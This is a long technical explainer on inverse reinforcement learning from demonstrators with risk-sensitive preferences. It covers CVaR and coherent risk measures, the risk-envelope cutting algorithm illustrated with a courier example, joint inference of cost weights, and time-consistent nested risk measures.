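# Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrators with risk-sensitive preferences

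## What changes when the demonstrator is not risk-neutral?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. A program, called the learner, takes a record of behaviour, such as a driver's steering and braking or a traveller's choice of routes. It then searches for a reward function, a numerical scoring of situations and actions, that explains the behaviour. The person or agent whose behaviour was recorded is called the demonstrator, or "expert" in many papers.

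Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000. According to a survey by Rawat and Rust (2026), *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell wanted to model how humans and animals learn, and to supply a reward for programs that learn by trial and error. Such programs do very well at chess, where a win can count 1 and a loss −1. For a task like scrambling eggs, it is easier to demonstrate the task than to define a numerical reward for it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' route preferences, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

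Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator is risk-neutral and so cares only about the average outcome, not its spread. People who buy insurance do not behave this way, since on average they pay more in premiums than they get back. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* that the assumption causes two problems. It gives the learner a wrong model of how rewards lead to choices, which can distort the inferred reward. It also leaves no way to represent the demonstrator's attitude to risk separately, which may be of interest in itself.

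### The standard problem

The usual model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$, and transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$, which give the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

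Following a policy from a starting state produces a trajectory, and the return is the total reward along it. Some models stop after a fixed number of steps. Others run forever and multiply a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1, which keeps the total finite. Because transitions are random, the same policy can produce different returns on different runs, so each policy has a distribution of returns. A risk-neutral demonstrator ranks policies by the mean of that distribution. Roboticists often use costs instead of rewards. Total cost is the negative of the return, so bad outcomes are at the high end of its distribution.

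The learner sees the trajectories but not the rewards. This omission is what makes the problem "inverse", as Kang (2026) puts it in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. To get from actions back to rewards, the learner needs a model of how the demonstrator chooses, and IRL has two standard ones. Under the optimal model, the demonstrator always takes the action with the highest expected return. This is simple but brittle, because a single slip in the record has probability zero under the true reward. Under the Boltzmann model (also "softmax" or "logit"), better actions are exponentially more likely:

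$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q(s,a'))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better action. At $\beta=0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the formula approaches the optimal model. With $\beta=1$, an action worth 2 units more than the only alternative is about 7.4 times as likely to be chosen.

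Researchers disagree about what the randomness in the demonstrator's choices represents. In Bayesian IRL, a 2007 method that weighs many candidate rewards by their probability, it represents error. Economists who use the same formula attribute it to temporary influences on the chooser that the observer cannot see. Others assume that the demonstrator gets a bonus for being unpredictable. Kang proves that the economists' account and the bonus account imply identical behaviour when their scales match, so a record of states and actions cannot show which is correct.

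All these readings define $Q$ as an expected return. How often a Boltzmann demonstrator makes mistakes depends only on the gaps between expected returns, so its mistakes cannot produce a consistent preference for the safer of two options when that option has the lower expected return.

### A gamble and a sure cost

Suppose a demonstrator must choose between a sure cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 10 with probability 0.2 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's mean cost is $0.2\times 10 = 2$, so a risk-neutral demonstrator takes the gamble.

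Now take a demonstrator who judges options by their bad cases. A risk measure is a function that turns an uncertain cost into a single number, by which the demonstrator then ranks the options. The mean is one risk measure. Another is the conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$, the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. At level 0.4, the worst 40 per cent of the gamble consists of the 20 per cent of cases that cost 10 plus another 20 per cent that cost nothing:

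$$\text{CVaR}_{0.4}=\frac{0.2\times 10+0.2\times 0}{0.4}=5$$

The sure cost has a CVaR of 4 at every level, so this demonstrator pays the 4.

The split in the numerator needs care because the gamble has only two possible costs. For continuous costs, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) defines CVaR as the expected cost given that the cost is at least its $(1-\alpha)$-quantile, the threshold above which the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes lies. The gamble's 0.6-quantile is 0, and every outcome reaches that threshold, so this formula would return the plain mean of 2. Averaging over exactly the worst 40 per cent of the probability avoids this error.

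For levels between 0.2 and 1, the gamble's CVaR is $2/\alpha$, which rises from the mean of 2 at $\alpha=1$ to the worst case of 10 at $\alpha=0.2$ and equals the sure cost at $\alpha=0.5$. Demonstrators with a level above 0.5 therefore choose the gamble, and those with a level below 0.5 choose the sure cost. Neither choice is a mistake, and demonstrators can choose differently even when they agree completely on the outcomes' costs and probabilities.

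A risk-neutral learner has no good way to describe demonstrators who choose the sure cost. If it knows the costs and uses the Boltzmann model with $\beta=1$, it gives that choice a probability of about 0.12, and ten such choices in a row a probability of about six in ten billion. Lowering $\beta$ to 0 raises the latter only to about one in a thousand. If the learner does not know the costs, it can instead make sense of the choices by supposing that the bad outcome costs more than 20.

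### Where a risk attitude can enter

The risk attitude is the part of the demonstrator's evaluation, other than their reward and beliefs, that makes their choices differ from risk-neutral ones. CVaR is one way to model it, and the alternatives differ in which part of the evaluation they change.

The oldest approach changes how much outcomes matter. If a demonstrator treats a cost $c$ as $c^2$, the gamble scores $0.2\times 100=20$ and the sure cost scores 16, so the demonstrator chooses the sure cost. Lazzati and Metelli's model applies an increasing utility function $U$ to the total return. A linear $U$ gives risk neutrality, a concave $U$ (one that flattens as returns rise) gives risk aversion, and a convex $U$ gives risk seeking. They also prove that $U$ makes no difference when transitions are deterministic, because an increasing function doesn't change the ranking of guaranteed returns.

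Expected utility theory, the classical account of rational choice under risk, supports curved utility, but Singh and colleagues doubt that the theory describes people well. They cite decades of experiments that contradict it and a calibration theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin, which shows that a utility curve bent enough to explain slight caution over moderate stakes implies absurd caution over large ones. This is a serious worry for a learner that observes choices at small stakes and predicts behaviour at large ones. It probably matters less when the stakes stay in the range the learner has observed.

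Another approach leaves the costs alone and reweights the probabilities. If the demonstrator treats the 0.2 chance of the bad outcome as if it were 0.5, the gamble scores 5. Any weight above 0.4 is enough to make the demonstrator pay. CVaR at level 0.4 gives the weight of 0.5, because it divides the probabilities of the worst cases by 0.4, which makes each count two and a half times. A distortion risk measure generalises this by reweighting outcomes according to their rank from best to worst.

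The same arithmetic has a second interpretation. The demonstrator may have in mind a set of probability distributions, the risk envelope, and judge each option by its highest expected cost over that set. If the envelope allows the bad outcome a probability of up to 0.5, the result is again 5. Singh and colleagues rely on a theorem that every coherent risk measure, one that satisfies four consistency axioms, takes this worst-case form. They value the breadth of coherent risk measures, which range from risk-neutral to purely worst-case evaluation.

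Behavioural economists add a reference point, the level from which a person counts gains and losses. Take a demonstrator who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains. If the reference point is a cost of zero, both options are losses, weighted at 6 for the gamble and 12 for the sure cost, so the demonstrator gambles. If the same person already counts the 4 as lost, the sure cost counts as zero. The gamble then offers a 0.8 chance of gaining 4, worth 3.2, and a 0.2 chance of losing 6, weighted at 3.6. The demonstrator now chooses the sure cost, although only the reference point has changed.

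Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, combines a reference point with distorted probabilities and a sensitivity that falls as gains or losses grow. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) point out that people in experiments with one-off decisions are typically risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore want a model in which one person can be both, depending on the frame of reference. An exponential utility, a common choice in engineering, cannot do this because it curves the same way everywhere.

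The choice among these approaches affects what a learner predicts next. Adding an unavoidable cost of 4 to both options makes the gamble cost 14 or 4 and the sure option cost 8. The CVaR demonstrator still chooses the sure option, because the CVaR of each option rises by 4. The demonstrator who squares costs now gambles, because the expected squared cost is 52 for the gamble and 64 for the sure option. A learner that had observed only the first choice could not have predicted which option the demonstrator would take.

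### Known and unknown probabilities

So far the demonstrator has known the probabilities. Decision theorists call this situation risk, and call it ambiguity when the probabilities are unknown. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, and drawing the winning colour pays $10. Most people prefer the first urn when red wins and also when black wins, but no single estimate of the second urn's mix can justify both preferences.

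A set of distributions can explain these choices, whereas changing the utility of the $10 cannot, since the prize is the same in every case. Someone who considers many possible mixes, and assumes the worst one for whichever colour wins, will choose the first urn both times. Singh and colleagues count the ability to represent such choices as a main advantage of coherent risk measures for safety-critical settings such as driving. Their demonstrator knows which disturbances can occur but not how probable they are.

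The same envelope can fit demonstrators with different beliefs and attitudes to risk. Suppose the true chance of a bad outcome is 0.2 and the envelope reaches 0.5. The demonstrator may know the chance and dislike the gamble, or may have no idea of the odds and fear that the chance is as high as 0.5. A risk-neutral demonstrator who wrongly believes the chance is 0.5 would also fit. Learning methods usually rule out this last case by assuming that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct. Rawat and Rust observe that even methods that never estimate transition probabilities make this assumption.

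### Three learning problems

Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three tasks, according to what the learner knows at the start:

- **Learn the risk attitude, given the reward.** If the learner knows the costs in the gamble and assumes a CVaR demonstrator, seeing the sure payment tells it that the level is below 0.5.
- **Learn the reward, given the risk attitude.** If it knows instead that the level is 0.4, the same payment tells it that the bad outcome costs more than 8. Ordinary IRL is the special case in which the given attitude is risk neutrality.
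- **Learn both.** This task needs the fewest assumptions, and Lazzati and Metelli call it the most interesting and the most challenging.

The reward can plausibly be known in some cases, because some decisions involve prices. Ratliff and Mazumdar model a passenger who repeatedly decides whether to accept a ride at the current surge price or wait for a better one. They build the rewards from Uber's fares and travel times in Washington, D.C., plus an assumed satisfaction that falls with time, and then infer the risk attitudes of simulated passengers. When a driver follows another car closely, there are no prices to use, so the learner has to assume how bad a collision is compared with falling behind, or infer it together with the driver's caution.

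Two groups developed risk-sensitive IRL separately in 2017. Earlier work included a 2001 method by Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Dirk Ormoneit for inferring utilities from behaviour in decision trees. Ratliff and Mazumdar, who first posted their paper in March 2017, drew on behavioural economics. They built on *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* by Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), which had fitted a learning model with features of prospect theory to people's choices and brain scans. In July, Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017) presented *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* at a robotics conference. They tested their method on ten people in a simulated driving game, and Singh and colleagues later extended the work. Ratliff and Mazumdar objected that the roboticists did not distinguish the reward from the decision-making model. Singh and colleagues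 replied that the behavioural approach has to fix the risk measure and the form of the utility function in advance, and that both are hard to know for a given application.

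## How can a demonstrator's risk measure be inferred when the costs are known?

Majumdar and colleagues begin with the easiest version of the problem, in which the demonstrator makes single, separate decisions and the learner knows the costs. Only the risk measure is unknown. Singh and colleagues later used the same algorithm and proved what it learns in the long run.

In this example, the demonstrator is a courier who chooses a spot to wait each day along a 4-kilometre road. One of three customers, A, B or C, then calls, and the cost is the squared distance from the spot to that customer. The customers' positions change from day to day. On the first day, A is at kilometre 0, B at kilometre 2 and C at kilometre 4, so waiting at kilometre 3 costs 9 if A calls and 1 if B or C calls.

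The customers' positions are the state $x$, and the waiting spot is the control $u$. The call is the disturbance, one of a finite list of events that the demonstrator does not control. The possible costs of a choice form a vector $g(x,u)$ with one entry per disturbance, here $(9,1,1)$.

### Four axioms for a risk measure

The learner considers only coherent risk measures. The idea comes from finance, where Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure $\rho$ should have. For any uncertain costs $Z$ and $Z'$:

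- Monotonicity: if $Z\le Z'$ whatever happens, then $\rho(Z)\le\rho(Z')$.
- Translation invariance: $\rho(Z+a)=\rho(Z)+a$ for any fixed amount $a$.
- Positive homogeneity: $\rho(\lambda Z)=\lambda\rho(Z)$ for any $\lambda\ge 0$.
- Subadditivity: $\rho(Z+Z')\le\rho(Z)+\rho(Z')$.

*How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) explains the axioms of coherent risk measures by imagining an agency that requires a deposit of $\rho(Z)$ before a robot with uncertain cost $Z$ may operate. If one robot costs more than another in every kind of weather, its deposit must be at least as large. Adding a fixed fee of 100 to the cost raises the deposit by 100, and doubling every cost doubles the deposit. The deposit for two robots together is at most the sum of their separate deposits, because one may do well when the other fails.

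Some familiar measures break these rules. Majumdar and Pavone compare a controller whose equally likely costs are 1, 2, 3 and 4 with another whose costs are 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse and sometimes better. But the mean plus the variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.44 for the second, so a robot that minimises this sum picks the worse controller. The demonstrator in the previous section who squared costs broke translation invariance, because an unavoidable extra cost changed their choice.

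Whether the axioms describe people is less clear. Positive homogeneity means that the size of the stakes never matters, so someone who accepts a gamble over cents must accept the same gamble over thousands of dollars, which many people would not do. Majumdar and Pavone also question subadditivity for tasks such as keeping a humanoid robot's torso upright while it looks at a target, because the robot can't do the two parts separately. In the axioms' favor, Singh and colleagues point to a closely related model by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, which did better than several rivals in an experiment on one-stage decisions. However, that model restricted the set of distributions more than Singh and colleagues' model does.

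### The risk envelope

The axioms help the learner because of the representation theorem behind the worst-case interpretation in the previous section. In exact terms, a risk measure over $L$ possible disturbances is coherent if and only if it has a closed, convex risk envelope $\mathcal P$ such that

$$\rho(Z)=\max_{q\in\mathcal P}\sum_{j=1}^{L}q_jZ_j.$$

This formula obeys the axioms. For example, adding a fixed amount to the cost raises the expected cost by that amount under every distribution, so it raises the largest expected cost by the same amount. Every coherent measure also has such a set, though this is harder to prove. The learner can therefore search for a set of distributions instead of a formula.

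The possible distributions over three disturbances form a triangle, called the probability simplex. At each corner, one particular customer is certain to call. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.1 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. If a risk-neutral courier knows them, the courier's envelope is that single point. At the other extreme, the envelope is the whole triangle, and the courier considers only the worst possible cost.

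CVaR lies between the two. Its envelope contains every distribution obtained by multiplying the true probabilities by factors between 0 and $1/\alpha$ (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*). At $\alpha=0.4$, the courier allows A a probability of up to 0.25, B up to 0.75 and C up to 1. The envelope grows as $\alpha$ falls, and at $\alpha=0.1$ it fills the triangle.

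An envelope can also have a shape that no CVaR level produces. CVaR is law-invariant, meaning that two costs with the same distribution always have the same risk. Majumdar and Pavone want robots to satisfy this as an extra axiom, but coherence does not require it. A courier with a coherent risk measure may therefore exaggerate the chance of a call from A but not from B. The envelope may also exclude the true probabilities. For example, a courier who is certain that A will never call has a coherent risk measure and will look reckless. Singh and colleagues assume only that the envelope is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the learner does not need to know how many corners it has.

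### From an observed action to a cut

The demonstrator solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_u\ \max_{q\in\mathcal P}\ g(x,u)^{\top}q.$$

The courier picks the spot whose worst expected cost is lowest. Expected cost is linear in $q$, so the worst case always occurs at one of the envelope's corners. The problem is therefore to find the smallest number $\tau$ for which some spot $u$ satisfies $g(x,u)^{\top}v_i \le \tau$ at every corner $v_i$.

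The learner sees the chosen action $u^*$ in state $x^*$ and works backwards. It uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, a standard set of equations and inequalities that a solution to such a problem has to satisfy. Here they imply that some weighted average $\bar v$ of the worst corners makes the expected cost flat at $u^*$:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{L}\bar v_j\,\frac{\partial g_j}{\partial u}(x^*,u^*)=0.$$

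There is one such equation for each control. When a control is at its upper or lower limit, an inequality replaces the equation, because the demonstrator might have gone past the limit if they could.

With squared distances, the equation has a simple meaning: $u^*$ is the caller's average position under $\bar v$. Suppose the courier waits at kilometre 3 on the first day. Then $\bar v$ must put the caller at kilometre 3 on average. Many distributions do that, and the learner does not know which of them is $\bar v$. It takes the one with the highest expected cost:

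$$\tau'=\max_{v}\ g(x^*,u^*)^{\top}v,$$

where $v$ ranges over the distributions in the simplex that satisfy the optimality conditions. This is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. For the courier, the answer gives A a probability of 1/4 and C a probability of 3/4, so $\tau'=\tfrac14\cdot 9+\tfrac34\cdot 1=3$.

Now the learner can conclude that every distribution $q$ in the envelope satisfies $g(x^*,u^*)^{\top}q\le\tau'$. To see why, let $\tau^*$ be the courier's true worst expected cost at kilometre 3:

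1. The unknown $\bar v$ has expected cost $\tau^*$ and is one of the candidates in the linear program, so $\tau'\ge\tau^*$.
2. No distribution in the envelope has an expected cost above $\tau^*$, since $\tau^*$ is the worst case.

The inequality defines a halfspace, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In this example, the inequality is $9q_A+q_B+q_C\le 3$. The three probabilities sum to 1, so this simplifies to $q_A\le 1/4$. We can infer from one choice of waiting spot that the courier does not take seriously any chance above 1/4 that A will call, because a courier who did would have waited closer to A.

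### Why the result is an outer approximation

The algorithm starts with the whole simplex and makes one such cut for each demonstration. If the demonstrations are optimal, no cut removes any part of the true envelope. The remaining region therefore contains the envelope and is usually larger, so it is called an outer approximation.

Two couriers show why the learner cannot simply choose a smaller set. One uses CVaR at level 0.4, and the other is risk-neutral and knows the true probabilities. On the first day both wait at kilometre 3, so the learner observes the same action and makes the same cut, $q_A\le 1/4$. This cut runs exactly along one side of the CVaR courier's true envelope. The risk-neutral courier's envelope is a single point with $q_A=0.1$, far inside the cut, and the true worst expected cost is 1.8 instead of 3.

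On the second day B is at kilometre 0, A at 2 and C at 4. The risk-neutral courier waits at 2.6, and the CVaR courier waits at 2, halfway between B and C. If the learner observes 2.6, it adds a cut that limits B's probability to at most 0.35 plus a third of A's. If it observes 2, the new cut removes nothing, even though this is also evidence, because a risk-neutral courier with the true probabilities would not have waited there. A cut can only remove distributions from the set, so it can't record that the envelope must be larger than a single point.

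The learner therefore treats a demonstrator as extremely cautious until their actions show otherwise. A large inferred envelope may mean that the person is cautious, or only that the demonstrations were uninformative. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note that one participant's envelope in the 2017 driving game covered almost the whole simplex, which they attribute to redundant demonstrations. The direction of a cut depends only on the cost vector at the observed action, so similar situations produce nearly parallel cuts. In one of their simulated examples, the 10th and 29th demonstrations shrank the envelope, but the 31st and 47th did not.

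Mistakes are a more serious problem because the method assumes that every demonstration is optimal. Suppose the CVaR courier means to wait at kilometre 3 on the first day but stops at 3.2. The linear program now gives $\tau'=2.56$. The resulting cut permanently removes the distribution with 1/4 on A and 3/4 on C, which is in the true envelope and is the reason the courier wanted to wait at 3.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

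After the first cut, the linear program can search only the part of the simplex that remains, instead of the whole simplex. This lowers $\tau'$ and makes the later cuts at least as deep. Singh and colleagues use this tighter version to prove that the learner's predictions become exact, under these assumptions:

- There are infinitely many demonstrations, all optimal, and their states are dense in a closed, bounded and convex region. Dense means that the demonstrations come arbitrarily close to every state there.
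- The cost under each disturbance is strictly convex in the control, so the demonstrator always has a single best action. It also changes continuously with the state.
- For each disturbance, the controls that keep the cost below any given level form a bounded set.

Let $\mathcal P_\infty$ be the set that remains after all the cuts, and let $u(\mathcal P,x)$ be the best action in state $x$ for a demonstrator with envelope $\mathcal P$. Then $u(\mathcal P_\infty,x)=u(\mathcal P,x)$ for every state in the region.

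The main step of the proof is to show that, after each cut, a demonstrator with the remaining set as their envelope would have chosen the observed action. This holds because the observed action is the best response to the distribution that solves the linear program, and that distribution is the worst one remaining at the observed action. Since the demonstrated states come close to every state in the region, and the best action changes continuously, the actions implied by the remaining set match the demonstrator's across the whole region in the limit.

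If the costs are not convex, the remaining set still contains the true envelope, but Singh and colleagues leave open the question of when the predicted actions converge.

The theorem guarantees matching actions, but $\mathcal P_\infty$ can still differ from the true envelope, as it does for the CVaR courier. With squared distances, the courier always waits at the caller's average position under whichever distribution in the envelope has the largest variance. Without any limits, that distribution would put half the probability on each of the two outermost customers. If A is outermost, the limit of 1/4 on A prevents this, and at most 3/4 is left for B. The separate limit of 3/4 on B therefore never affects where the courier waits. A courier with only the limit on A would behave identically for every arrangement of customers, and the algorithm will end with that larger envelope however long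 the courier is observed.

Demonstrations show only which of the available options the demonstrator judged best, so they may not determine a unique envelope. Ang, Sun and Yao (2015) state in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures* that a coherent risk measure determines its envelope uniquely, but that result requires the risk of every possible uncertain cost. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) makes a related point about inverse optimisation, the general problem of inferring an objective from decisions. Several preferences may fit the observed decisions and still agree on the quantity someone wants to predict. In the courier example, the preferences that fit all predict the same spot as long as costs remain squared distances. If the company introduced a large fine for reaching B late, the limit on B could start to matter, and the learner might predict the wrong spot.

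When several risk measures fit the data, another approach is to choose one by a rule. In *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* (2016), Li asks the user for a reference risk function and finds the function closest to it that makes the observed decisions optimal. Li's method does not require positive homogeneity, and it can impose law invariance. Suppose the only data come from the courier's first day and the reference is expected cost under the true probabilities. Li's method will return risk neutrality, which already explains the choice, and predict a wait at 2.6 on the second day. The halfspace method predicts 2 from the same record. The data support both predictions equally. They differ because Li's method stays close to the reference, whereas the halfspace method assumes as much caution as the record allows.

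### How quickly it learns in simulation

Singh and colleagues tested the algorithm on a simulated system with 10 state dimensions, 5 controls and 3 disturbances. The next state was a linear function of the current state and the controls, with a different random pair of matrices for each disturbance. Costs were quadratic, and the true envelope was the smallest convex shape around a set of random points in the triangle. The inferred envelope was close to the true one after about 20 sampled states. The error in predicted actions, measured on 30 separate demonstrations, was already low after about 10 sampled states.

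These numbers are small, but the test was favourable because the simulated demonstrator followed the model exactly and made no mistakes. The dimensions also helped, since five controls supply up to five equations and three probabilities that sum to 1 leave only two unknowns. Unless several controls are at their limits, the equations will usually leave $\bar v$ as the only candidate, so $\tau'=\tau^*$ and the cut touches the true envelope. The courier problem has the same two unknowns but only one control, which is why the first cut could be so loose. A problem with many more disturbances than controls would probably need more demonstrations.

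Chen and colleagues ran the original algorithm on six random systems of the same size, 30 times each, with 100 steps per run. It often converged quickly, but redundant demonstrations made some runs much slower. In their simulations each state followed from the one before it, as a real demonstrator's states do, while Singh and colleagues drew every state independently. This may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

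### What the learner must know in advance

The method does not assume a formula for the risk measure, but the learner must know the cost function and the dynamics, which turn a state, a control and a disturbance into the next state. It must also have the complete list of disturbances, though not their probabilities. If the courier also worries about a fourth customer who is not on the list, the learner will misread that worry as a view about A, B or C. Chen and colleagues add that the method assumes a fixed envelope, although people may revise their view of the risks as they watch what happens.

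The inferred risk attitude depends heavily on the assumed costs. Suppose the learner assumes that a call from A costs twice the squared distance, perhaps because A is an important client. The same wait at kilometre 3 then gives the limit $q_A\le 1/7$ instead of $q_A\le 1/4$, so the learner infers that the courier worries less about a call from A.

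## Can the costs and the risk measure be learned together?

A learner that assumes the wrong costs will misread the courier's caution, so Singh and colleagues also try to infer the costs. The learner is given a list of features, which are measurable quantities that might matter to the demonstrator, and assumes that the cost is a weighted sum of them. To infer the costs, it then only has to estimate the weights.

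### One decision with unknown weights

Suppose that only two customers can call today, A at kilometre 0 and C at kilometre 4. The courier dislikes being far from the caller, and also dislikes waiting far from the depot, which is next to A at kilometre 0. The features are the squared distance to the caller, with weight $c_1$, and the squared distance to the depot, with weight $c_2$. In general, the cost when disturbance $j$ occurs is

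$$g(x,u)_j=\sum_h c_h\,\phi_h^{[j]}(x,u),$$

where $\phi_h^{[j]}$ is the value of feature $h$ under that disturbance. Doubling every weight doubles every cost, and by positive homogeneity this changes no choice. The learner can therefore require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, and it learns only their relative sizes. Whoever writes the features has to get their signs right, because a non-negative weight can't turn a cost into a benefit.

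The optimality conditions from the known-cost method now multiply two unknowns, the probability $v_j$ and the weight $c_h$. A linear program can't handle such products. Singh and colleagues get around this by treating each product as a single new unknown, $z_{jh}=v_jc_h$. The expected cost becomes

$$\sum_{j,h} z_{jh}\,\phi_h^{[j]}(x,u),$$

which is linear in $z$. The program maximises this expression at the observed action, subject to the optimality conditions. It also requires every $z_{jh}$ to lie between 0 and 1 and all of them to sum to 1, as they must when the probabilities and the weights each sum to 1. As before, each demonstration yields a cut, but the cut now removes tables of products instead of probability distributions.

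For the courier, the optimality condition reduces to $u^*=4z_{C1}$, where $z_{C1}$ is the probability of a call from C times the weight on the caller's distance. If the courier waits at kilometre 1.2, then $z_{C1}=0.3$ and the cut is $z_{C1}\le 0.3$. A courier would wait there if they gave C a probability of 0.75 and the caller's distance a weight of 0.4, or if they gave C a probability of 0.3 and the caller's distance a weight of 1, ignoring the depot.

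The learner can predict new actions without deciding between these couriers. Let $\mathcal P_z$ be the set of tables that remain after all the cuts. The learner predicts the action whose worst expected cost over $\mathcal P_z$ is lowest. If the demonstrations are optimal, $\mathcal P_z$ contains every table that the demonstrator's real weights and envelope could produce. It also contains many others, so the predicted demonstrator may be more cautious than the real one.

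### Getting the weights and probabilities back

Separating the weights from the probabilities is still useful because the set $\mathcal P_z$ can have a very large number of corners, which makes predictions slow. A separate risk envelope also helps when the same person faces a new task with different costs.

Suppose the courier gives A a probability of 0.25 and C a probability of 0.75, with weights of 0.4 on the caller's distance and 0.6 on the depot's. With a row for each customer and a column for each feature, the table of products is

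$$z=\begin{pmatrix}0.10 & 0.15\\ 0.30 & 0.45\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows sum to the probabilities, 0.25 and 0.75, and the columns sum to the weights, 0.40 and 0.60. Adding $v_jc_h$ over all features $h$ gives $v_j$ because the weights sum to 1. Similarly, adding over all $j$ gives $c_h$ because the probabilities sum to 1.

This table has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other. Here the second row is three times the first. The linear program does not impose this property, and it accepts the following table equally well:

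$$z'=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.70\\ 0.30 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

This table also has $z_{C1}=0.3$, so it is consistent with the wait at kilometre 1.2. Its sums give estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 for the probabilities and 0.3 and 0.7 for the weights. But a courier with those values has $z_{C1}=0.3\times 0.3=0.09$ and would wait at kilometre 0.36, not at the observed 1.2. No single set of weights could produce this table, because it describes someone who cares only about the depot if A calls and only about the caller if C calls.

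Requiring rank one would exclude such tables, but it would bring back the products that the new variables replaced. For a 2-by-2 table, the requirement is $z_{A1}z_{C2}=z_{A2}z_{C1}$. The rank-one tables do not form a convex set, because the average of two of them usually has rank two.

More data may not solve the problem either. The distance to the depot is the same whichever customer calls, so $z_{A2}$ and $z_{C2}$ affect the courier's choice only through their sum. No arrangement of customers can show how that sum divides between the two rows. Any feature that the disturbance does not affect, such as the effort of the action, causes the same problem.

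Singh and colleagues therefore suggest that the learner compute the row and column sums at every corner of $\mathcal P_z$ and trust them only if the resulting weights cluster tightly and the corners are close to rank one. After the single observation at kilometre 1.2, the six corners give weights of 0, 0.3 or 1 for the caller's distance, while the true weight is 0.4. These weights don't cluster tightly, so the learner would correctly treat the estimates as unreliable.

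Singh and colleagues tested joint learning in a simulation, using the system from their test with known costs and a cost built from three random quadratic features with random weights. After 200 demonstrations, the estimated weights clustered tightly near the true ones, and the estimated envelope was close to the true envelope. With known costs, about 20 sampled states had been enough to estimate the envelope. The test does not show whether fewer than 200 demonstrations would be enough when the costs are unknown, but the problem is clearly harder. A table of three disturbances and three features has eight unknowns, compared with two when the costs are known, and each demonstration still gives at most five equations. The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because its proof assumes known costs.

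### Why risk over time needs nested measures

Most behaviour involves a series of decisions, with new information arriving in between. The simplest approach is to apply a risk measure such as CVaR to the total cost of the series, but this can lead a demonstrator to reject later a plan they preferred at the start.

Suppose a courier who uses CVaR at level 0.5 can keep a delivery or pay 6 to cancel it. Later, the courier will learn whether there are roadworks, which is as likely as not. With roadworks the delivery costs exactly 5. Without them it costs 10 with probability 0.25 and nothing otherwise, which also has a CVaR of 5. So whatever the news is, the courier will then prefer the delivery to a cost of 6. Before the news, however, the worst half of all outcomes consists of the 12.5 per cent that cost 10 and another 37.5 per cent that cost 5:

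$$\text{CVaR}_{0.5}=\frac{0.125\times 10+0.375\times 5}{0.5}=6.25.$$

The courier therefore pays to cancel a delivery that, in every case, they would later have wanted to keep. Majumdar and Pavone give a similar example with CVaR at level 2/3. The reverse can happen with other risk measures. *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control* (2015) describes an uncertain cost that is riskier than a sure cost of 50 in every later state, yet beforehand looks less risky than the sure cost.

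A time-consistent demonstrator avoids such reversals. If two plans have the same costs up to some later time, and from then on the first is no riskier than the second whatever has happened, then the first is no riskier now. A risk measure has this property if it evaluates the plan one stage at a time, from the end backwards:

$$\rho_{0:T}=Z_0+\rho_0\Big(Z_1+\rho_1\big(Z_2+\dots+\rho_{T-1}(Z_T)\big)\Big).$$

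Here $Z_t$ is the cost at stage $t$, and $\rho_t$ is a one-step risk measure that the demonstrator applies once the events up to stage $t$ are known. The sequence of assessments forms a dynamic risk measure. Majumdar and Pavone cite a theorem by Andrzej Ruszczyński that, under mild conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. In the courier example, the risk is 5 after either kind of news, so the nested risk is also 5 and the courier keeps the delivery.

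Nesting makes the risk attitude harder to interpret, as Majumdar and Pavone concede. CVaR at level 0.5 can weight a bad event as if it were twice as likely. When a demonstrator applies it at two stages, it can weight two bad events in a row as if they were four times as likely. The same one-step measure therefore distorts probabilities more over a longer plan.

People may not be time-consistent, as *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control* (2017) notes, although it defends the property for automatic controllers. If a person cancels the delivery because the total cost has a CVaR of 6.25, a learner that assumes nested CVaR will infer a level below about 0.42, when the true level is 0.5.

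Singh and colleagues use nested measures and also assume that the demonstrator has the same risk envelope at every stage and in every state. Without this restriction, a learner could choose a new envelope for each state and could probably explain almost any sensible behaviour after the fact. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) gives a similar construction, which starts from a given policy and builds one-step measures that make it time-consistent. This works under certain assumptions, mainly that no other policy is uniformly better.

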